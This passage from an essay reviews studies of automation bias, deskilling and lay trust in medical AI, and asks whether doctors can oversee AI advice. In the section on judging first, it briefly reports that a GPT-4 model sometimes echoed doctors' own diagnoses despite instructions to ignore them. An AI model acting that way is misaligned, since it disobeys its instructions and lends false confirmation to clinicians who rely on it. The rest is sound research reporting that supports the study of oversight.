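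Surgeons did much worse in a small experiment with 19 participants. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) reports that they accepted 43 of 71 incorrect AI suggestions about where to cut (61%). They accepted 77% of the correct ones, so they could tell good suggestions from bad to some extent. But if 90 out of 100 suggestions were correct, surgeons who accepted them at these rates would reject about 21 correct suggestions and only about four wrong ones. The harm from rejecting correct suggestions would depend on where the surgeons cut instead, because more than one incision may be acceptable.

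*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors become suspicious of an AI system once its errors are common. With the system's help, 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the system was 96% accurate, then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten.

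Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Anyone who realised the system was now always wrong could have scored 100% by giving the opposite answer. Afterwards, only six of the 48 said unprompted that it had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when researchers asked directly about changes.

Some participants seem to have doubted themselves rather than the AI. Half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the system's. These first answers did not become less accurate, but participants' confidence in them fell, and it began to fall before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% may have led people to blame their own hearing. The experiment compressed a decline that might take months in a hospital into 40 recordings, so it may overstate how easily a failing system goes unnoticed,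 or understate it, since real failures can be subtler.

### What training and explanations can do

All the doctors in Qazi's trial had taken the AI course, so, as Bihorac points out, the trial can't show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have lost far more than 14 points, or no more than that. Finding out would require randomly assigning some doctors to the course and then giving everyone the same flawed advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions work suggesting that doctors benefit more from LLMs after training in AI literacy. But getting more out of good advice is a different skill from spotting bad advice, and a doctor who has learned to use a tool well may also rely on it more.

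A course can teach doctors that LLMs invent evidence, but it can't tell them which answers contain it. Gaube and colleagues propose showing new users a collection of test cases that demonstrates a particular system's strengths and weaknesses. These cases could give doctors the feedback missing from most of the experiments that Berger and colleagues re-examined. A hospital would have to repeat the exercise after major software updates.

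In the 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, some clinicians were given explanations that highlighted the areas of a chest X-ray the model had used. This recovered little of the accuracy they had lost. An explanation should let a doctor judge the reasons behind an answer, but highlighting doesn't show how the model got from those areas to its answer, so the doctor still can't tell whether the inference was sound.

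When an AI gives written reasons for its answer, a physician has more to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several explanation formats in radiology. Physicians were better able to identify and correct the model's errors when it explained the reasoning behind its diagnosis.

A study led from Columbia University found less benefit. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had 153 primary care doctors diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs each, with AI suggestions that were right about 79% of the time. Some doctors saw only the suggestion and a confidence score. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by an LLM. Accuracy rose by about 26 points with the bare suggestion and 18 points with the LLM's explanation, but this difference was not statistically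 significant. Zewe's account from MIT, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, nevertheless says that clinicians did best without an explanation. The LLM's explanations more clearly helped doctors match their confidence to their accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also report that wrong suggestions did the doctors almost no harm, and attribute this to their expertise. Medical students, who had less, were more inclined to defer. But without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, and wrong advice can do almost no harm to a doctor who would have been wrong anyway. The result is therefore weak evidence that doctors resist wrong advice.

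### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Many researchers recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. People who start from a suggested answer tend to look for evidence that fits it and to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A doctor who first writes down her own view can revise it using the AI's answer, and will notice if the two conflict. Bihorac reports that a 2026 review in JAMA Internal Medicine recommended that software developers build in this step.

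*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American doctors, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other answered first, using conventional sources, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise those answers after reading its response. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the doctor's and point out where they disagreed.

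Doctors scored 85% on average when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% without AI. The three-point difference was not statistically significant. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who gave their own first, and that difference was significant.

The trial included no planted errors, and the AI averaged 87% by itself. Doctors who stay close to the answers of an AI this good will tend to score well. The trial therefore indicates how much judging first may lower doctors' scores when the AI is good, but not how well it protects patients when the AI is wrong. Even doctors who had committed to their own decisions first sometimes changed them for the worse. After they consulted the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and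 fell in 8%.

Judging first also took slightly longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631. The 57-second difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the procedure. For a doctor with 20 such cases a day, these differences would add 19 to 31 minutes.

The order also affected what the AI wrote. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that when the model had seen the doctor's three diagnoses, its own list included all of them 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The model sometimes followed the doctor's answers despite instructions to disregard them. A doctor may take such a response as confirmation, even though the AI has partly repeated her own opinion.

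A simple solution to this problem is to give the AI the case without the doctor's answer. Bihorac advises hospitals buying a diagnostic tool to ask for a demonstration in which the doctor and the AI each record an impression before seeing the other's. The AI can work while the doctor is thinking, so this need not take longer than the version Everett and colleagues tested.

The Columbia study compared showing doctors the AI's suggestion first with letting them judge first, using an AI that was sometimes wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the university's own account, stresses that doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first, especially if an LLM explained it. With those explanations, the share of deferential doctors was 19 percentage points higher. Xu and colleagues see this as clear evidence for letting the doctor judge first. But once both groups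 had seen the same information, their accuracy did not differ.

The measure of deference is also crude. Xu and colleagues counted a doctor as deferential if she gave no correct answers in the cases where the AI was wrong, and each doctor saw only two or three such cases. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have had roughly a three in four chance of getting them all wrong. This inflates the number of deferential doctors under both orders, so it doesn't explain the increase, but it makes the figures hard to interpret.

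Schlicker's experiment is a harder test, because the participants could do the task well without help. Judging before they saw the AI's answer did not protect them from its errors. In the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong, participants who judged first ended up with 52% correct answers, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Those who judged first had abandoned their own judgments, often when they were right.

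Their first answers could still have been useful to the hospital. In the earlier example, a doctor who was right 80% of the time disagreed with a 90% accurate system in 26% of cases. If the system were always wrong, she would disagree with it in 80% of cases. A hospital that logged first answers could see this rise even if no individual doctor noticed it. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions, using tools that track results across many patients.

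Patients may also prefer this order. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports that people's aversion to AI in diagnosis disappeared when the doctor looked at its output only after making her own assessment. Participants thought this order protected against overreliance, though the trials have not yet shown that it does.

### Warning signals

A warning signal shows doctors which answers to check most closely. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a trial posted in June, tested such a signal with 72 doctors. All of them had at least ten hours of training with LLMs, according to the trial's registry entry on Decentrialz. They assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors.

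In this trial, both groups of doctors saw the flawed advice. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to give them realistic expectations, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light signal for each case. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. If the flawed advice lowered scores about as much as in the first trial, the signals recovered roughly half of the loss. This comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different doctors.

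The design doesn't show which of the two signals helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because a general accuracy figure doesn't identify the wrong answers. A general figure may even backfire if the system later gets worse, as it did in Schlicker's experiment.

The ratings behind the traffic light came from three other LLMs, each from a different model family, and Qazi and colleagues averaged their scores. This makes the signal easy to produce, but the study probably overstates how well it would work in practice. The researchers had put the errors into ChatGPT's advice themselves, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. But LLMs often share errors, so if ChatGPT made a mistake unaided, the wrong answer might get a green light. A doctor who saw that light would have less reason to check the answer than if there had been no light.

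Reading a traffic light takes a few seconds, but when the light is red, the doctor has to work through the case again, which could take around ten minutes for cases as complex as those in the trial by Everett and colleagues. A signal that flagged one case in ten would therefore add about a minute per case on average, similar to the time added by judging first. A signal that flagged half of them would add five minutes, and busy doctors would probably start to ignore it.

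### Withholding doubtful answers

A system that can identify its doubtful answers could also withhold them from the doctor, which researchers call selective prediction. This should prevent anchoring, because the doctor never sees the wrong answer, and it saves her the time of reading and rejecting it. But if a withheld answer was correct, she loses the time it would have saved.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested selective prediction, in which a model withholds some predictions and defers to the clinician. The study involved 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. These patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of the three, which need different treatments. The AI made a separate prediction for each condition. Some clinicians saw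 every prediction. Others saw a message that the model was deferring to them in place of each wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so their system withheld errors much more reliably than a real one would.

For the predictions that the system marked as doubtful, the clinicians' treatment decisions were as follows:

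| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct decisions** | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| **Patients without the condition who were treated for it** | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| **Patients with the condition who were not treated for it** | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Clinicians seem to have taken the lack of a prediction about a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, or to have concentrated on the conditions for which the AI did give predictions. Either way, they made omission errors even though the system had explicitly indicated that it was withholding a prediction. Jabbour and colleagues warn that missed treatment may be the more dangerous mistake in these patients.

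When the AI withheld its predictions, the rate of missed treatment rose by only two points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, compared with 13 points among the others. This may mean that people learn to interpret withheld predictions, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience with AI may not be the reason. Jabbour and colleagues think that formal training might help. Before they could continue, clinicians had to confirm that a withheld prediction left open whether the patient had the condition and that they should decide for themselves, but this brief explanation was evidently not enough.

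## Do experts lose the skills they need to check AI?

Warning lights, withheld predictions and the rule that doctors judge a case before seeing the AI's answer all rely on doctors to solve difficult cases. These safeguards protect patients only if doctors can still solve those cases themselves, and working with AI every day may make them less able to.

### How oversight could weaken unnoticed

A doctor needs skill to notice an AI system's mistakes, and she keeps that skill by practising. If AI takes over the task, she practises less and her skill fades. She then becomes worse at catching the AI's mistakes, while hospitals, regulators and patients still treat her oversight as a safeguard.

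Suppose an AI tool misses 10 of every 100 growths in the bowel, and the doctor using it spots six of those 10, so together they miss four. After some years of relying on the tool, she spots only three of the 10, so they miss seven. They still find 93 of every 100 growths, which may be more than she ever found alone, and the hospital's figures look good. But she now catches half as many of the tool's mistakes, and nobody will find out how much her own ability has declined until the tool breaks down.

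Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a similar gap in research on AI at work. AI companies have millions of records of what people do with AI, but these don't show whether the same people are becoming more or less capable without it.

The argument could fail at any step. Some skills survive long periods with little practice. Doctors can also learn from AI. An endoscopist who sees the tool mark a flat growth she had overlooked may recognise the next one unaided. Checking an answer sometimes takes less skill than producing it, but this doesn't help when the tool has missed something, because the doctor then has to find it without the tool's help.

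### Losing a skill, never gaining it, or learning it wrong

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with distinguishing three risks. Deskilling is losing a skill one already had. Never-skilling is failing to develop a skill because AI did the work a trainee would have learned from. Mis-skilling is learning bad habits from AI, as when a trainee whose tool keeps marking harmless folds of the bowel starts to mistake them for growths.

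A deskilled doctor can refresh her skills, but one who never acquired them has to learn them from scratch. Mis-skilling, in which a doctor learns the system's errors, may be the worst of the three for oversight. She will make those errors even when she works alone, so she is no longer an independent check on the system, and she may feel quite confident.

Experienced doctors can suffer from never-skilling too. A specialist with 30 years of practice may have seen a particular rare disease only once, and if AI handles the next few cases, she will remain a beginner with that disease.

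### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most direct clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen as she works. Researchers measure her performance by how often she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

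Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021, then used it on some days and not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the tool's introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years' experience. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5).

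In a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study by Budzyń and colleagues the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues were more cautious in their reply to letters about the study, saying they had designed it to generate hypotheses.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison centres that went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382, with and without AI, in the second. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted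 for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences. Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study also lacks data on how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

The results with AI switched on raise further doubt. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted examinations, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. In an earlier trial, the same tool had raised detection by about a fifth. If the patients had stayed the same, the doctors would have had to get so much worse that the tool could not make up for it. A change in the patients would explain both figures more simply.

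The decline also varied between centres. Detection fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at the centre with the highest initial rate, and from 21.7% to 20.9% at the centre with the lowest. Unusually high figures tend to drop when measured again, even if nothing has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened here.

Three months also seems too short for doctors with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like, especially as they were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. If AI did cause the fall, it more likely did so by making them less attentive. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when an AI tool was on. Inattention would harm patients as much as lost skill, but it might be much easier to reverse.

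The study found no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed at about 0.06, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a decline in detection.

### Colonoscopy studies that found no decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. From 2021 to 2023, they compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors' adenoma detection rates without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates seemed to improve in unaided examinations, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could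 hide a modest loss of skill from using AI.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Neither experienced nor inexperienced endoscopists were significantly less likely to find a polyp of at least 5 mm during an examination in the last phase than in the first.

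The Norwegian result makes a lasting fall as large as the Polish one unlikely among experienced doctors, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. It may also be weak evidence about doctors who depend on AI, because the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the tool than without it and may never have relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference, that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and that any harm may disappear once doctors stop using it.

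The largest study covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities that received an AI tool and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. The comparison facilities make this much better evidence of the tool's benefit than a before-and-after study would be.

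It doesn't measure unaided skill, because the doctors at the 42 facilities had the tool available throughout the second period. If their own detection rate had fallen to 46% and the tool had added nine points, the result would have been about the same. The missing figure is easiest to see beside the other studies:

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after doctors had used it |
|---|---|---|---|
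| **Poland, experienced doctors** | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| **Norway, experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Norway, inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **US Veterans facilities with AI** | 50.7% | 54.9% | Not measured |

The percentages can be compared only within a row, because the Norwegian trial counted polyps by size and the patients differed between countries. The Veterans study suggests that any loss of skill was smaller than the benefit of the tool, so patients were better off as long as the tool was working.

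The Polish result has had more influence than the others. *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, reports finding direct evidence on deskilling in only one study, the Polish one, although the Japanese study had come out a year earlier and the Norwegian trial in June.

### What happens when AI help stops

Experiments outside medicine can remove AI at random without putting patients at risk. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, adults worked through 11 fraction problems, and some of the adults had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and set three more problems. People who had been given GPT-5 solved 71% of these, while the others solved 77%.

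In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, people who had lost access to AI got 76% of the questions right and skipped 8%, while the others got 89% right and skipped 1%. The first fractions experiment found a wider gap, 57% to 74%, but it excluded people who had solved too few of the earlier problems. Weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers, which probably exaggerated the gap.

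Part of the gap is probably due to missed practice, because the people without AI had just worked on 11 problems, while most of the others had asked for the answers. Adults can't have forgotten fractions after a quarter of an hour with a chatbot, but the skipped questions suggest that they had also become less willing to make an effort, much as the Polish endoscopists may have become less attentive. Nobody's pay depended on correct answers, so a doctor with a patient in front of her has stronger reasons to try. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so the effect may not last.

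How people used the AI seemed to matter. Those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the fraction problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who had never had AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern in its logic-puzzle experiment. People used AI more when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. In both experiments people chose how much help to ask for, so those who asked for more may have differed from the rest in other ways.

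### Whether trainees learn less

Trainees have more to lose, because they are still acquiring the skills that AI might replace. Vaishya and Vaish imagine a resident planning treatment for a complex fracture with a system that classifies the fracture and recommends how to fix it. She could become very good at checking such answers without learning to produce one. In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) argue that trainees learn by taking on progressively harder cases under supervision, and that AI may take away that part of the work.

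In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested something close to this by asking software engineers to write programs using a code library that was new to them, with or without AI. According to an account published by the AI company Anthropic, there were 52 participants, mostly junior. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. They did worse at reading code and finding errors in it, the skills they would need to supervise an AI that writes code.

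In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those without it on an unaided test straight afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The benefit lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had let it write for them.

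The best evidence that design matters comes from a trial of about 1,000 high-school students by Bastani and colleagues, which Fan describes. Students who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A second group, whose version gave hints instead of solutions, did 127% better during practice, and their exam results were not detectably worse than those of students who had never had AI. The researchers decided who got which version, so the students' own choices can't explain the difference.

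Evidence from medical training is thinner and more favourable to AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* pooled 12 randomised trials in which trainees practised on simulations. AI-assisted training was better than ordinary teaching for surgical and other invasive procedures, and no different for diagnosis. Many of the AI systems monitored trainees performing a procedure and gave them feedback, so the trainees still did the work. Monnerat notes in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* that there is still no direct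 evidence that AI causes never-skilling in clinical trainees.

### Practising and testing without AI

The most common proposal is regular practice with AI switched off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues recommend scheduling it in routine work or in simulations, in a 2025 letter about the Polish study that has the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Aviation is the usual model. The US Federal Aviation Administration tells airlines that pilots must keep up their manual flying, and Vaishya and Vaish want surgeons to do the equivalent.

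The Polish study does not fit this remedy well, although the remedy's supporters often cite it. The endoscopists in it already did almost half of their examinations without AI. If AI did make them worse, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Doctors may also need feedback on their unaided work, such as a colleague or the AI reviewing the recording afterwards and pointing out what they missed.

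Switching AI off also puts patients at risk. In the Veterans study, adenoma detection rose by 4.2 percentage points with AI and fell by 0.7 without it, a difference of about five points. At that rate, about one in 20 patients examined on an AI-free day would leave with an adenoma that the doctor might otherwise have found. Simulations and recorded examinations avoid this risk, but doctors may concentrate harder in an exercise than at the end of a long clinic.

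Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately, because combined figures can hide a decline in unaided performance. This is hard to do for individual doctors. By the usual sample-size formula, reliably detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 800 unaided examinations before and another 800 after. Testing doctors on recordings with known growths would be much faster. Hospitals could include some recordings in which the AI's marks are wrong, as in the trials with planted errors, since a doctor who can find growths unaided may still accept a false reassurance from the AI.

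Tests may also encourage better habits. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people who practised on the programming site Codeforces. Signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the rosters of two elite contests. The paper's interpretation is that qualifying tests taken without AI admit people who use AI to add to their practice and exclude those who use it instead of practising. Even if such tests don't teach the skill, they would at least identify who has it.

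A test of skill can become outdated, however. Germenis (2026) argues in *Ontological deskilling* that doctors can keep an old skill that no longer applies, because medicine now groups patients by molecular markers or predicted risk instead of familiar diagnoses. Passing an exam on the old categories would not show that a doctor could check a system that uses the new ones.

*Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that hospitals should perhaps restrict trainees' access to AI until they have basic competence. In the Norwegian results, however, only the inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving it to trainees first. Both recommendations have a basis, because restricting access could benefit a trainee's future patients and early access could benefit her present ones. A supervisor could protect present patients by re-examining the bowel after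 the trainee works unaided, but that takes up an expert's time.

An option with fewer drawbacks is to let trainees use AI only after they have committed to an answer. Vaishya and Vaish suggest then asking them what the AI added and where it might be wrong. Answering first did not reliably improve accuracy in the trials with practising doctors, but those trials didn't measure learning. The main benefit for trainees may be the practice, which they would get even when the AI's answer was better than theirs.

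### When losing a skill does no harm

People have given up many skills to machines without regret. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that calculators did not ruin pupils' grasp of mathematics, as people had feared, because schools kept teaching the basics and moved on to harder reasoning. Van de Sande and colleagues see a similar "skill reallocation" in colonoscopy, where a doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for growths can spend more effort exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter.

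This reply is good when the machine is dependable, a backup exists and nobody needs the old skill for anything else. It fails if the doctor may have to work without the machine, such as during a computer failure or at a clinic that doesn't have one. It also fails if the machine does only part of the job. In the Veterans study, the tool did not increase detection of sessile serrated lesions, a flatter kind of growth that can also lead to cancer. An endoscopist who waits for the tool to mark something could miss more of these lesions even as her adenoma detection improves.

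People need some skills in order to learn others. Hardly anyone needs to add fractions by hand, but pupils who can't do it struggle with algebra. Similarly, a radiologist may need to read thousands of ordinary scans before she can interpret an unusual one, which is the kind the AI is most likely to get wrong.

The argument that a lost skill is obsolete is weakest when doctors use that skill to check the AI. A hospital can't call the skill obsolete and also count a doctor's approval as a safeguard. Emanuel and colleagues avoid this contradiction by proposing that AI work alone on some tasks. A hospital that keeps the doctor in charge has to pay for the practice and testing she needs to check the AI reliably, or find a check that doesn't depend on her, such as regularly comparing the AI's output with biopsy results.

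## What happens when the public gets answers from AI in place of sources and experts?

Most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom or a drug lack the training that helps doctors overseeing an AI system judge its advice, and nobody reviews the answer before they act on it. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41% said that a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. If the answer wrongly reassures them, they may never see a doctor.

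### One answer in place of a list

Someone who gets a list of links from a web search can see who published each page and may notice that some pages disagree. If an AI system writes a single answer from the same pages, she may not learn whether a claim came from a medical association or a supplement company, whether other experts dispute it, or where to check it.

Ozturkcan (2026), in *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures*, calls this "zero-click AI" because the reader gets an answer without opening any sources. Ozturkcan argues that it reliably does harm when three conditions hold together. The answer doesn't show its sources prominently, it takes readers' attention away from the people who wrote them, and the platform's rules give those writers no return and no way to contest what the platform does. Ozturkcan doesn't consider the harm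 inevitable, because these conditions result from decisions by companies and regulators. A platform could name its sources by default, show several views side by side and share revenue with the writers.

Naming sources may not change much by itself. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check them against a source. But people who open only the first link in a list also miss disagreements between sources, so the figure doesn't show how much checking has been lost.

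Lists of links also have problems. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that online health information is often inconsistent and hard for laypeople to evaluate, and that search results can emphasize severe but unlikely diseases and make people more anxious. Chatbot users value being able to ask follow-up questions and get explanations that fit their situation. Someone who can't make sense of three conflicting web pages may well be better off with one clear answer, provided it is right.

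### Why people stop saying "I don't know"

A clear answer can also make people forget how little they know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could get advice from an LLM, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen questions that this model almost always got wrong.

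In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those with access to it declined only 6%. Later experiments added money. Participants in the paid groups gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the fourth experiment, which had 843 participants and reminded the paid groups of this rule at every question, the results were:

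| | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI, unpaid** | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| **AI available, unpaid** | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| **No AI, paid** | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| **AI available, paid** | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Under the payment rule, these percentages amount to an average loss of about 36 cents for people with AI and 3 cents for people without it. With money at stake, people with AI asked for advice less often and got more answers right, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. Results were similar in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, as it does in search summaries.

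Across the unpaid groups, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time and people without it 27.5%, so some people must have given up their own correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. People with AI were also much more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the unpaid groups and from 38 to 74 in the paid groups.

The researchers picked questions the model would get wrong, so these figures don't measure how often AI misleads people in everyday life. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly. Declining less often is sensible when the advice is usually good, and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested how people behave in that case. They also didn't compare AI with a search engine. A web page with the same wrong answer might have had a similar effect, though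 they suspect that a single decisive answer is riskier than search results that may conflict.

How much people defer seems to depend on the question. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither kind changed what they did with the money. People may find it easier to resist advice about how much to give, which depends largely on their own values, than an answer about a film they barely remember.

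### How laypeople judge medical answers

Laypeople also find it hard to recognise bad medical answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, an early version of a study later published in NEJM AI, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions and doctors' replies from an online health platform. An LLM answered the same questions, and four physicians judged 56% of its answers highly accurate and 44% less accurate.

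The researchers then showed a selection of the answers to 300 laypeople in three experiments. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than chance. Participants rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the less accurate ones about as highly as the doctors'. They also said they were likely to follow the less accurate advice, some of which was potentially harmful or would have led them to seek unnecessary medical care.

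One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The AI's answer was that surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". A layperson has no obvious way to tell that the AI's answer is worse, because it sounds more cautious.

The comparison may be unfair to doctors. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* points out that the doctors were volunteering short answers on a forum, and might have written better ones if they had known they would be compared with a model. The "less accurate" group also included some answers that no physician had called wrong, because three ratings of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough to put an answer there. The model is at least two years old, so its error rate is weak evidence about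 current chatbots. People's inability to spot the errors is less likely to have changed, and may have got worse if the remaining errors are subtler.

### The Oxford trial

Being able to produce the right answer isn't enough if a chatbot can't get it across to the user. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the Oxford study that Wachter cites against replacing doctors. Each participant read a description of a medical problem and imagined having it. They then named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three LLMs, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

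When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. For people using the same models, the figures were less than 34.5% and less than 44.2%. The control group was just as good as the AI users at choosing what to do, and better at naming a relevant condition. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if the AI users had scored 34%, the control group would have scored about 48%.

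Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important facts, and only seven of these users supplied more later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, well below their rate when given the full description. Many users then left that condition out of their final answer. Small differences in wording could also be dangerous. Two people described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain in similar terms, and the AI told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

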